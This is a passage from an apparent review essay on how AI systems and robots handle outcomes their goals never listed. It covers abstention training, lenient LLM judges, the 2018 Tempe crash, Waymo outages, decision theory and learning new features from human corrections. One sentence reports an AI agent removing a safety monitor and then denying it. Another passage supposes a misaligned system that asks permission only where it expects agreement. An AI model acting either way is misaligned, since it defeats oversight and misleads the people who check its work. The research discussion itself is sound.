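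The model also answered "I don't know" to 20.4% of the questions that did have an answer, only slightly more than the 18.8% before training. The share of these questions that it answered correctly rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. A model that got the same training without the unanswerable questions answered 67.5% correctly and abstained on just 0.5%, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points. But that model declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions.

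The penalty for needless abstention largely controls this trade-off. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if an answer exists, and can always explain what is missing if none exists. Let $q$ be the chance that there is no answer. The expected reward is $0.5(1-q)$ for answering and $q - (1-q)$ for abstaining, so abstaining is better when $q$ exceeds 0.6. Without the penalty, the expected reward for abstaining is $q$, so abstaining is better when $q$ exceeds one third. When Liang, Zhai and Kang removed the penalty, needless abstention rose to 36.2%, and the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose to 82.4%.

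The gains were also smaller on tests the researchers hadn't built. The model declined to answer 40.1% of unanswerable questions on Abstain-QA, up from 30.0%, and 91.4% on SelfAware, up from 82.3%.

A simpler scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p - 1$ on average, so the scheme tells the model to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that this threshold of 0.5 stays the same for every question. Their method adjusts how strongly training encourages abstention, using several sampled responses to the same question. If the model's attempts contain $n_c$ correct answers and $n_w$ wrong ones, the method adds

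$$1 - 2\hat{p}, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_w}$$

to the training signal for abstaining. With one correct answer and five wrong ones, this is about +0.67. With six correct answers it is −1.

The effect was modest. TIAR did better than the simpler scheme on a combined measure of needed and needless abstention on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost no change in accuracy. Another method trained a model to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers on questions it couldn't answer. That model abstained needlessly so often that its accuracy on one dataset was 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods.

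All these methods require knowing which answers are correct, so a model that can answer in any words can still be scored against a closed list. Suppose Alice's answer key contains only dirt, grass and target, and a careless rater recorded crusted lava as dirt. If the model answers "dirt" in all six attempts, $\hat{p}$ is 1 and TIAR discourages abstention as strongly as it can.

### Judges that must end with a verdict

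Developers increasingly use a language model as a judge to score another model's output. The judge can write anything before giving the score. But if the training program uses only the score, the judge's comments don't affect training unless they change the score.

Suppose a judge scores stories from 1 to 5 on plot, style and originality. It writes that the first letters of one story's lines spell out a hidden message, but gives the story a 4 because the rubric has no item for this. Another story gets a 4 with no such remark, and training reinforces both equally. The judge could lower the first score to 2, but the training data would then look the same as if the plot had been dull.

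The systems that train models to abstain use judges with this limitation. In Pan and colleagues' method, a language model must sort every reply into correct, incorrect or abstention. Liang, Zhai and Kang use a small model that compares each explanation of what is missing with a single reference explanation and must answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". If a question had two faults and the reference named only one, a model that spotted the other would probably get 0.3 points instead of 1.

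Giving the judge a longer list of rules doesn't reliably help. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) found that a judge may detect a violation when it checks one rule alone but miss it when it checks a set that includes the same rule. In one example, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and recommends trying it for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when given OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains that rule.

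Every model tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew, and the inconsistency almost always made the judge more lenient. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably fix it, but clearer rules and further training helped. These judges missed violations of rules they were given, so there is little reason to expect them to report harms that no rule mentions.

A natural fix is to let the judge return a verdict such as "the rubric does not cover this". Kim and Jung's results suggest that the prompt should also state plainly that the rubric may be incomplete. The verdict is useful only if the training program handles it separately from an ordinary low score and someone who can revise the rubric reads the judge's explanation.

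### Measuring values with and without fixed answers

Researchers face the same choice between lists and free text when they study what values a language model expresses. Many use the Political Compass Test, which offers four levels of agreement with each statement and no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reviewed 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models and found that most forced the models to choose one of the listed answers.

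In the paper's experiments, models gave different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice, and changed again when the models could write an open-ended reply, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Forcing a choice gives a model a position on the compass even if it would otherwise have written "it depends on the tax", so the answer may reflect the format more than any stable opinion.

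It is less clear which way forced choice biases the results. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. But Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns once models could answer freely. Free text isn't always the most reliable format. Shen and colleagues tested ten models on the World Values Survey and got the steadiest results by measuring the probability each model assigned to a given answer, instead of having it write one.

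Researchers also have to map free text onto some list before they can count it. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) uses a language model to find values in another model's free text, and reports more valid measurements than fixed questionnaires give. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models express in answers of different lengths, but records them as weights on a list of 301 values. A list that long will miss less than a four-point scale, but it still can't record a value outside the 301.

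### Specifications that rely on judgement

AI companies now publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and some call for judgement in situations the written rules don't cover. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

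These values don't depend on a list of outcomes. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the affected people's circumstances. Alice's robot could act on both values by avoiding lava that only the robot foresaw.

OpenAI limits this freedom. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". It also warns against a model that privately decides what people really want, because this takes the decision away from them. OpenAI wants the model to point out overlooked consequences and help the user think about them, without treating its prediction of the user's view as a decision.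 A robot following this approach would tell Alice about the lava and ask what she wanted.

This lets the model reject an incomplete list, but only if it first detects that something is missing. OpenAI also weakened one relevant protection. According to Mowshowitz, users can now override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which they couldn't do before. Many outcomes missing from a list are side effects, and a user who overrides the principle may not have thought of them either.

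Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. The hope is that a model that cares about people will avoid harming them even in ways that no rule describes. A rule against damaging the robot would keep it out of lava but not out of a bystander's garden. Both approaches depend on the model applying what it learned in training to cases unlike those it trained on.

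There is little direct evidence about how well models do this. OpenAI has released an evaluation suite for its Model Spec and reports that GPT-5 and later models follow the Spec more consistently than earlier ones. That is encouraging, but a test suite contains only cases that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and it is testing new ways to teach the values. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, which is a kind of harm people had already foreseen.

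Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent advice on writing such documents and lists eight open problems.

Researchers could test judgement more directly by adapting the removed-option experiments. They could leave one kind of harm out of both the specification and the training examples, then check whether the model still objects to it. As in ArcticAbstain, they would also need matched cases without the harm, because a model that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

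## What should a system do once it has labelled an outcome unknown?

If Alice's robot correctly labels a patch of lava "unknown", it still has to decide whether to cross, stop or turn back. Besides the label, it needs a prediction of what the unknown thing will do, a value for encountering it, and a fallback, which is what a system does after abstaining or labelling something unknown. Designers have to supply all three in advance, and a bad choice can make the label useless. Stopping, following a default rule, assuming the worst and asking a person each fail in some situations, so the right fallback depends on the consequences of a delay and who is available to answer.

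### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

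Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which covered unknown objects. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software also stopped using the object's previous positions, so it lost the evidence of which way the object had been moving.

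The table shows how the software labelled the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
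| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A person who walks at 5 feet per second covers 26 feet in 5.2 seconds, almost the width of two lanes on that road. But the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the left lane, and neither would have put her in front of the car. Only at 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was partly in the car's lane, did the software treat her, labelled "other", as an obstacle. It planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

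The car could have stopped if it had predicted her path a little earlier. Its software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, which it covers in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. The car still had just enough time to stop 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software labelled her a "bicycle".

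By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not have avoided the woman without braking harder than its limits allowed. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such emergencies, because the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make one less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

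The "other" class was only part of the problem. "Pedestrian" was on the list, so the software had failed to recognise a listed category rather than met a new one. The designers had also left out crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a goal the software could assign to a pedestrian. If it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her speed. The labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" also did harm, because they led the software to predict that she would travel along the left lane.

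The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Other factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

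Uber had removed other protections too. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

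After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. It also added jaywalking as a possible goal, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it would have recognised a pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made many changes at once, so the simulation can't show how much each one helped. Keeping the previous positions addresses a basic mistake, because a system can detect that an object is moving into the car's lane without identifying the object.

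### Stopping, default rules and worst cases

A system can stop when it labels an outcome unknown, and this may seem like the safest response. Arizona's rules for testing cars with nobody inside require developers to state that a car can reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails. The definition of that condition gives a complete stop as its example.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed how this can go wrong. The traffic lights went out while driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, were on the streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become an obstruction in an earthquake,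 flood or fire.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. It suggested that the gridlock may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. When a whole fleet stops in response to the same unexpected event, it can close a road rather than just cause the nuisance of one stopped car.

A sudden stop may also cause a rear-end collision. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say why these collisions happened, so it's unclear how many followed unnecessary braking.

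A default rule lets the system keep going. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a default works only in the kind of situation its designers had in mind. Police directed traffic at some junctions that day, and a car that applied the four-way rule there could have disobeyed an officer. Uber's treatment of "other" objects as stationary was also a default rule, and it would have worked well for objects that don't move, such as a cardboard box.

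Worst-case reasoning protected the robot in Lavaland when its sensors could distinguish lava from the terrain it knew. But it can be harmful when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose a robot is carrying insulin to a clinic and the only road has been resurfaced with red gravel that it doesn't recognise. If it assumes the gravel is deadly, it stays put and the patient goes without insulin. Worst-case reasoning also gives no guidance when every route crosses something unknown. If the robot assumes the same disaster on two routes, it has no reason to prefer the one where the unknown patch is probably a puddle.

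### Giving "none of the above" a utility

A less extreme approach is to weigh an unknown outcome by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Standard decision theory can't do this directly, because it assigns utilities only to listed outcomes. Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, add a consequence, $x$, meaning "none of the above", and give it its own utility.

Their theory starts with a set of actions and a set $C$ of known consequences. A state of the world specifies what each action would lead to, either a consequence in $C$ or $x$. In their example, a patient can take either of two medicines for the same condition. Each may succeed, fail, or have a long-term side effect that nobody has foreseen ($x$). With three possible results for each medicine, there are nine states, and only four don't involve $x$.

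Karni and Vierø prove that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising an expected utility that includes $x$. For an action $a$, it is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{c \in C} P(a \to c)\, u(c) + P(a \to x)\, u^*(x)$$

where $P(a \to c)$ is the total probability of the states in which $a$ leads to $c$. The number $u^*(x)$ represents the person's attitude to the unknown. A low value means fear and a high value means excitement.

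This number is hard to define in terms of choices, since nobody can bet on an outcome they can't describe. Karni and Vierø solve this by considering promises to deliver whatever new consequence turns up. Such a promise can apply only in states where something new turns up, because otherwise there is nothing to deliver. They also require that a person's ranking of these promises doesn't depend on what the person would receive in the states without surprises.

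To see how $u^*(x)$ can decide a choice, suppose the two medicines have these probabilities:

| Medicine | Success | Failure | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| New | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Let success have a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. The old medicine has an expected utility of 0.60, and the new one has $0.75 + 0.10\,u^*(x)$, so the new medicine is better if $u^*(x)$ is above −1.5. A patient with $u^*(x) = -1$ values the new medicine at 0.65 and takes it, while a patient with $u^*(x) = -3$ values it at 0.45 and stays with the old one. The two patients agree on every probability and on the value of success and failure, and differ only in the utility they assign to an outcome that neither can describe.

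If the analysis left out $x$ and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one, the new medicine's success rate would be 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83, and both patients would take it. Softmax produces the same error when it divides all the probability among the listed labels. At the other extreme, a patient with $u^*(x) = -1{,}000$ would refuse a new medicine with the same 0.75 chance of success unless the chance of a surprise was below 0.015%, and assuming the worst about an unknown outcome has much the same effect.

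The theory describes people's attitudes but doesn't establish which attitude is right, so Alice would have to choose a number for her robot. If she leaves it out and the robot adds up rewards along its route, unknown ground counts as zero, which is better than grass. Setting the number too high would also be dangerous, because if unknown ground were worth more than the target, the planner would search for it.

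A single number is also crude, because it gives lava, a puddle and a pot of gold the same value. The robot would also need the probability of $x$ for each route, but the Good–Turing estimate gives only an average. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to decisions over time, which a robot that plans many steps ahead would need. Both versions of the theory also cover how beliefs change once somebody discovers and names the new consequence.

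### Who decides what the goal leaves out?

The right value for an unknown outcome may depend on the situation, so someone may have to settle it when the outcome occurs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to the problem of incomplete contracts in law and economics. Real contracts can't specify what should happen in every circumstance, because people don't foresee everything and because some circumstances are too costly to write down or too hard to prove in court. The paper argues that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that designers should expect these gaps instead of treating them as mistakes.

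"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. A vase later appears in her path. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, while a robot with an equivalent reward would knock it over. Law and custom add implied terms to the worker's contract. If she broke the vase, her employer could charge her for it or fire her, and she would probably feel ashamed.

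A default rule such as "change as little as possible" would save the vase, but it would be wrong if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed and nobody cared about the vase. If the vase were sacred to those patients, the right choice might change again.

When a contract doesn't cover a decision, somebody still needs the authority to make it. A core result in economics is that this authority should go to the party whose uncontracted decisions have the larger effect on the joint outcome. If that is the agent, the owner may do best to sell the agent the whole business, so that the agent bears all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving an AI system people's true values. A more modest version would tie the system's reward to wider results. For example, a system that tags photographs could lose reward for bad publicity as well as for wrong tags.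 This would cover some harms that nobody listed, but only after people had noticed them.

Courts and customs also fill gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need something similar, in which a robot predicts what the surrounding community would condemn and counts that against an action. They think norms vary too much with context for designers to program in one community's set, so the robot would have to learn to read them, as the worker does. This should work well for vases, but it is less promising for an outcome so new that the community has no settled view of it. The robot may then have to leave the decision to a person.

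A person needs the practical ability to decide as well as formal permission. The researchers draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who call the right to decide formal authority and the ability to decide in practice real authority. The operator in Tempe had formal authority over the car for the whole trip, but she had only 0.2 seconds to use it once the alert sounded.

### Asking a person

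A person who has time to answer can still get it wrong. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

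The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, so the reason for the wrong answer isn't settled. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials said the vehicles had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year.

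The car in Austin asked a good question while it was safely stopped, as it should have been, but the answer led it to drive on illegally. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence to move than to stay stopped, such as agreement between two assistants. That would help less if the same sight, such as other traffic passing the bus, misled both of them.

Answers can also come too late. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sometimes sent requests to staff to confirm that it was safe to go through a dark traffic light. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. A team that can answer ten requests a minute keeps up if eight arrive each minute, but if 15 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait half an hour for an answer. Staffing for an average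 day isn't enough, because an unnamed outcome that affects a whole city makes every car send a request at the same time.

A system that asks also needs a second fallback to use while it waits. Waymo's cars waited in traffic, so asking had the same drawbacks as stopping. The company eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was also updating the cars with more context about regional power cuts. With that information, a car might not need to ask about each signal separately.

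Asking too many questions can also delay the important one, even without an emergency. Soares raised this concern about a learner that asks about wind and elevation long before it asks whether happy-looking humans need brains. Suppose a system has 1,000 questions, only one of which matters, and its operators answer 20 a day. In random order, they would reach the important question after 25 days on average. If the system could rank it among the top 50, they would reach it within three days.

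Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the information to produce such a ranking, because it could work out that they care more about brains than breezes. The difficulty is designing the system to use that information correctly. A ranking also reflects the system's misunderstandings, so an outcome it wrongly considers trivial would go to the bottom of the list.

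A rough calculation can help decide which questions are worth asking. Suppose crossing an unknown patch gains 1 point if the patch is harmless and loses 100 if it isn't, while a detour scores 0. If the chance of harm is 2%, crossing scores $0.98 - 2 = -1.02$ on average, so without help the robot should take the detour. If a person could reliably tell it whether the patch was harmless, it would cross only when safe and gain 0.98 on average. The question is therefore worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 0.98 points. If the person wrongly approved one in ten harmful patches, that limit would fall to 0.78.

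With a 0.1% chance of harm, crossing without asking is worth 0.899 points, and a reliable answer would raise this to 0.999. Asking therefore gains at most 0.1 points, so the robot shouldn't ask if answering would take much of anyone's time. But this depends on the robot's estimate of the danger, which could be badly wrong for crusted lava.

Counting a system's questions is also a poor way to judge whether it defers to people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to ask could be a sign of alignment, since a system loses less by being overruled if its goals already match people's. But a strategic, misaligned system could ask often about matters where it expected agreement and go ahead without asking where it didn't. They think a useful test would have to consider what the system asks about as well as how often.

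A system that very rarely asks its operator for input can make automation complacency worse. According to the NTSB, the operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

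## How can a goal gain new categories after deployment?

If Alice's robot asks about the same lava on every trip, her answers haven't improved its goal. To improve the goal lastingly, the robot's designers or the robot itself must notice that no category fits, form a new one, give it a value, and revise earlier judgments that relied on the old list. Researchers have methods for the first two steps that work in small settings. Values still come mostly from people, and few methods revisit old judgments. Manipulation is also a risk, because the system being evaluated against the goal often supplies the material for new categories.

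### Adding a category to a classifier

Bendale and Boult use the term "open-world recognition" for detecting unknowns and then learning them. Their definition has three components: a classifier that can answer "unknown", a labelling process that sorts the collected unknowns into new classes, and a learning procedure that adds those classes without retraining everything else. They would like to automate all three, but in their paper people do the labelling.

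The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm stores the average features of each category. An input's score for a category is proportional to $1 - d/\tau$, where $d$ is its distance from that average and $\tau$ is a cutoff. If the input is further than $\tau$ from every average, the algorithm labels it unknown. For example, if $\tau$ is 5 and a patch of lava is 7, 9 and 8 units from the averages for dirt, grass and target, the patch is labelled unknown. Once people have labelled enough such patches "lava", the algorithm averages their features and stores the result as a new category.

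In the largest test, the system started with 200 ImageNet categories, grew to 500, and then had to classify or reject photographs from those 500 and from 500 others it had never seen. It performed almost 74% better than a similar method that couldn't reject inputs. Learning the feature space took 22 hours, while adding a category only required computing an average. But the system learns the feature space while learning to tell the original categories apart, and the space stays fixed afterwards. If its features don't capture heat, the average for crusted lava may be very close to the average for dirt, and more labelled examples won't separate them.

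Adding a category can also change the probabilities of the old ones. A patch with logits of (4, 0, 0) has a softmax probability of 0.965 for dirt. If Alice adds a lava output and its logit is also 4, the probability of dirt drops to 0.49. Any threshold she tuned on the old probabilities now means something different. Bendale and Boult warn about this problem and avoid it by using scores that each depend on only one category.

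Open-world recognition doesn't assign values to the categories it adds. The classifier can now label lava, but Alice's reward table still lists only dirt, grass and target. The update could even make the robot less safe, because the robot used its fallback when lava was labelled "unknown", and the new "lava" label doesn't trigger it. Alice should keep the fallback for lava until she assigns lava a value.

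### Noticing that a correction makes no sense

A person who pushes a robot away from something reveals a gap in its goal and also some information about what the goal should be. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot arm that estimates how well its known features explain what a person does. It assumes that someone demonstrating a task chooses the path $x$ with probability

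$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, \theta^\top \Phi(x))}{\sum_{x'} \exp(-\beta\, \theta^\top \Phi(x'))}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ lists the features of the path, such as its total distance from a table, and $\theta$ sets how much each feature adds to the cost. $\beta$ measures how closely the person's choices follow those costs. Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with $\theta$. They fix the length of $\theta$ because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would not change the model's predictions.

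Suppose a person can take four possible paths, and the robot considers two explanations for the choice: the person cares about the table, or the person cares about the laptop. Under each explanation the paths have costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in different orders, and the path the person takes has a cost of 2 under both. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of that path is 0.016 under either explanation. With $\beta = 0$, meaning the known features had no effect on the choice, it is 0.25. If the robot initially considered the two values of $\beta$ equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 94% to $\beta = 0$. A low $\beta$ under every explanation suggests that a feature is missing.

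Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right explanation with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every explanation, because its model had no feature for distance from the person.

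The same request from a different starting position misled the robot. Some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. As in the crusted lava problem, a known feature that happens to fit can hide the fact that another feature is missing. Paths that avoided the person without regard to the laptop lowered the robot's confidence, so varied demonstrations help.

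The robot also raised false alarms. Its measure of closeness to the table favoured lowering the cup to the tabletop at once, but most people lowered it gradually. Their individual demonstrations therefore seemed poorly explained, even though closeness to the table was on the robot's list of features. The robot could identify that feature clearly only from all 12 demonstrations together.

For pushes during a task, the robot needs a faster estimate:

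$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

The person's push is $u$, and $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constants are $k$, the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$, the penalty on effort. If someone pushes the cup straight down to bring it nearer the table, the two pushes nearly match and $\hat\beta$ is large. But a person twisting the cup upright may also lower it by accident. If the robot's only feature is the cup's distance from the table, most of that effort doesn't change it, so $\hat\beta$ is small and the robot learns little from the push.

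In a study with another 12 people, when a push concerned a feature missing from this robot's list, it ended up closer to the desired behaviour than a robot that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two did equally well (p = 0.999). Participants noticed less unintended learning but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding them. This fits the method, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a push but does not teach it what the person wanted.

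Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask when its confidence is low, and that an assistive robot could dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on. Dismissing the correction seems a bad default for unnamed outcomes. If Alice shoves her robot away from lava, the robot would go back to its route because it has no feature that explains the shove.

### Teaching the missing feature

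In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead asks the person for "feature traces" when $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold. To give one, the person moves the arm from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak, for example outwards from directly above the laptop.

A small neural network then learns a function $\phi$, with values from 0 to 1, that falls along each trace. For any two points on a trace, the earlier one should score higher, and the training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for mistakes. All starting points should tie, and so should all end points. Just ten traces of 39 points each, the average length in the experiments, therefore give 7,500 comparisons.

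The new feature enters the goal with a weight of zero. The robot then goes back to the push it couldn't explain and updates the weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\left(\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\right)$$

If the planned path has a total laptop-closeness of 12, the corrected path has 4, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new feature gets a cost weight of 0.8. The push that revealed the missing feature also determines its weight, which open-world recognition does not provide.

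The researchers removed one feature at a time (closeness to the laptop, height above the table, or the person's personal space) and compared their method with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Their method came closer to the true reward across 10,000 test positions, regardless of the amount of data. It also kept improving with more data, while the network showed no such trend.

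Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator. Their features were far more accurate than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), though the researchers expect non-experts to do somewhat worse. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify which one is missing. Bobu and colleagues add that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach this way, and that they have not yet extended the method to images.

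Lava is also harder to teach because a trace starts where the missing feature is strongest. This is harmless when the robot starts above a laptop, but Alice would have to put her robot in the lava. To avoid this, she would need a simulator or recorded sensor readings.

The method also leaves old mistakes in place, because it updates only the weight of the new feature. If the robot had earlier mistaken a push about the laptop for one about the table, the wrong table weight would remain. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately before teaching the combined reward, so the robot has all the features when it sets the weights, but somebody has to know the full list of features at the start.

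### Searching for what nobody has noticed

A correction can reveal a missing feature only after a person has noticed a problem. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) study an agent that knows it may be missing something and searches for it. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning, lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Halpern and colleagues add an "explore" action that may reveal an action the agent didn't know about.

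Let $D(t)$ be the chance that the $t$-th attempt reveals the one missing action, after $t - 1$ failures. If $D(t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, the chance that the agent still hasn't found it after $t$ attempts is

$$\prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(s+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

This is 0.75 after one attempt and about 0.545 after ten, and it never falls to 0.5. The agent is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed however many attempts it makes, even if it knows that exactly one better action exists and what reward that action would bring.

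In general, the agent can learn to act almost optimally if $D(t)$, the chance of discovery on attempt $t$, has an infinite sum over all attempts. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there are cases where no algorithm can. A constant 1% chance is enough, and gives a 99% chance of discovery within 459 attempts. Randomly testing a finite set of options gives a constant chance, but if each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed, the sum may be finite.

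The same arithmetic applies to people looking for missing categories. If Alice's reviewers keep sampling the robot's logs at random, they should eventually find a recurring problem they can recognise. If they rely on brainstorming, and each session is much less productive than the last, they may never find it.

The model doesn't help with values, though. Halpern and colleagues say unknown states cause no major problems, because the agent can visit them and learn their rewards. This assumes the environment provides a correct reward for a state nobody listed, but Alice's reward table doesn't provide one.

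Their algorithm would also be dangerous for a robot near lava, because it encourages exploration by assuming that any action it hasn't tried often enough earns the highest possible reward. With 10 states, a maximum reward of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 10 steps for rewards to average out, the formula requires about 64 billion trials of each action in each state to guarantee good estimates. This is a worst-case figure, but even one trial of stepping into lava would be too many. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), which applies the model to robots, assumes that a robot can safely perform a useful action once it has discovered it.

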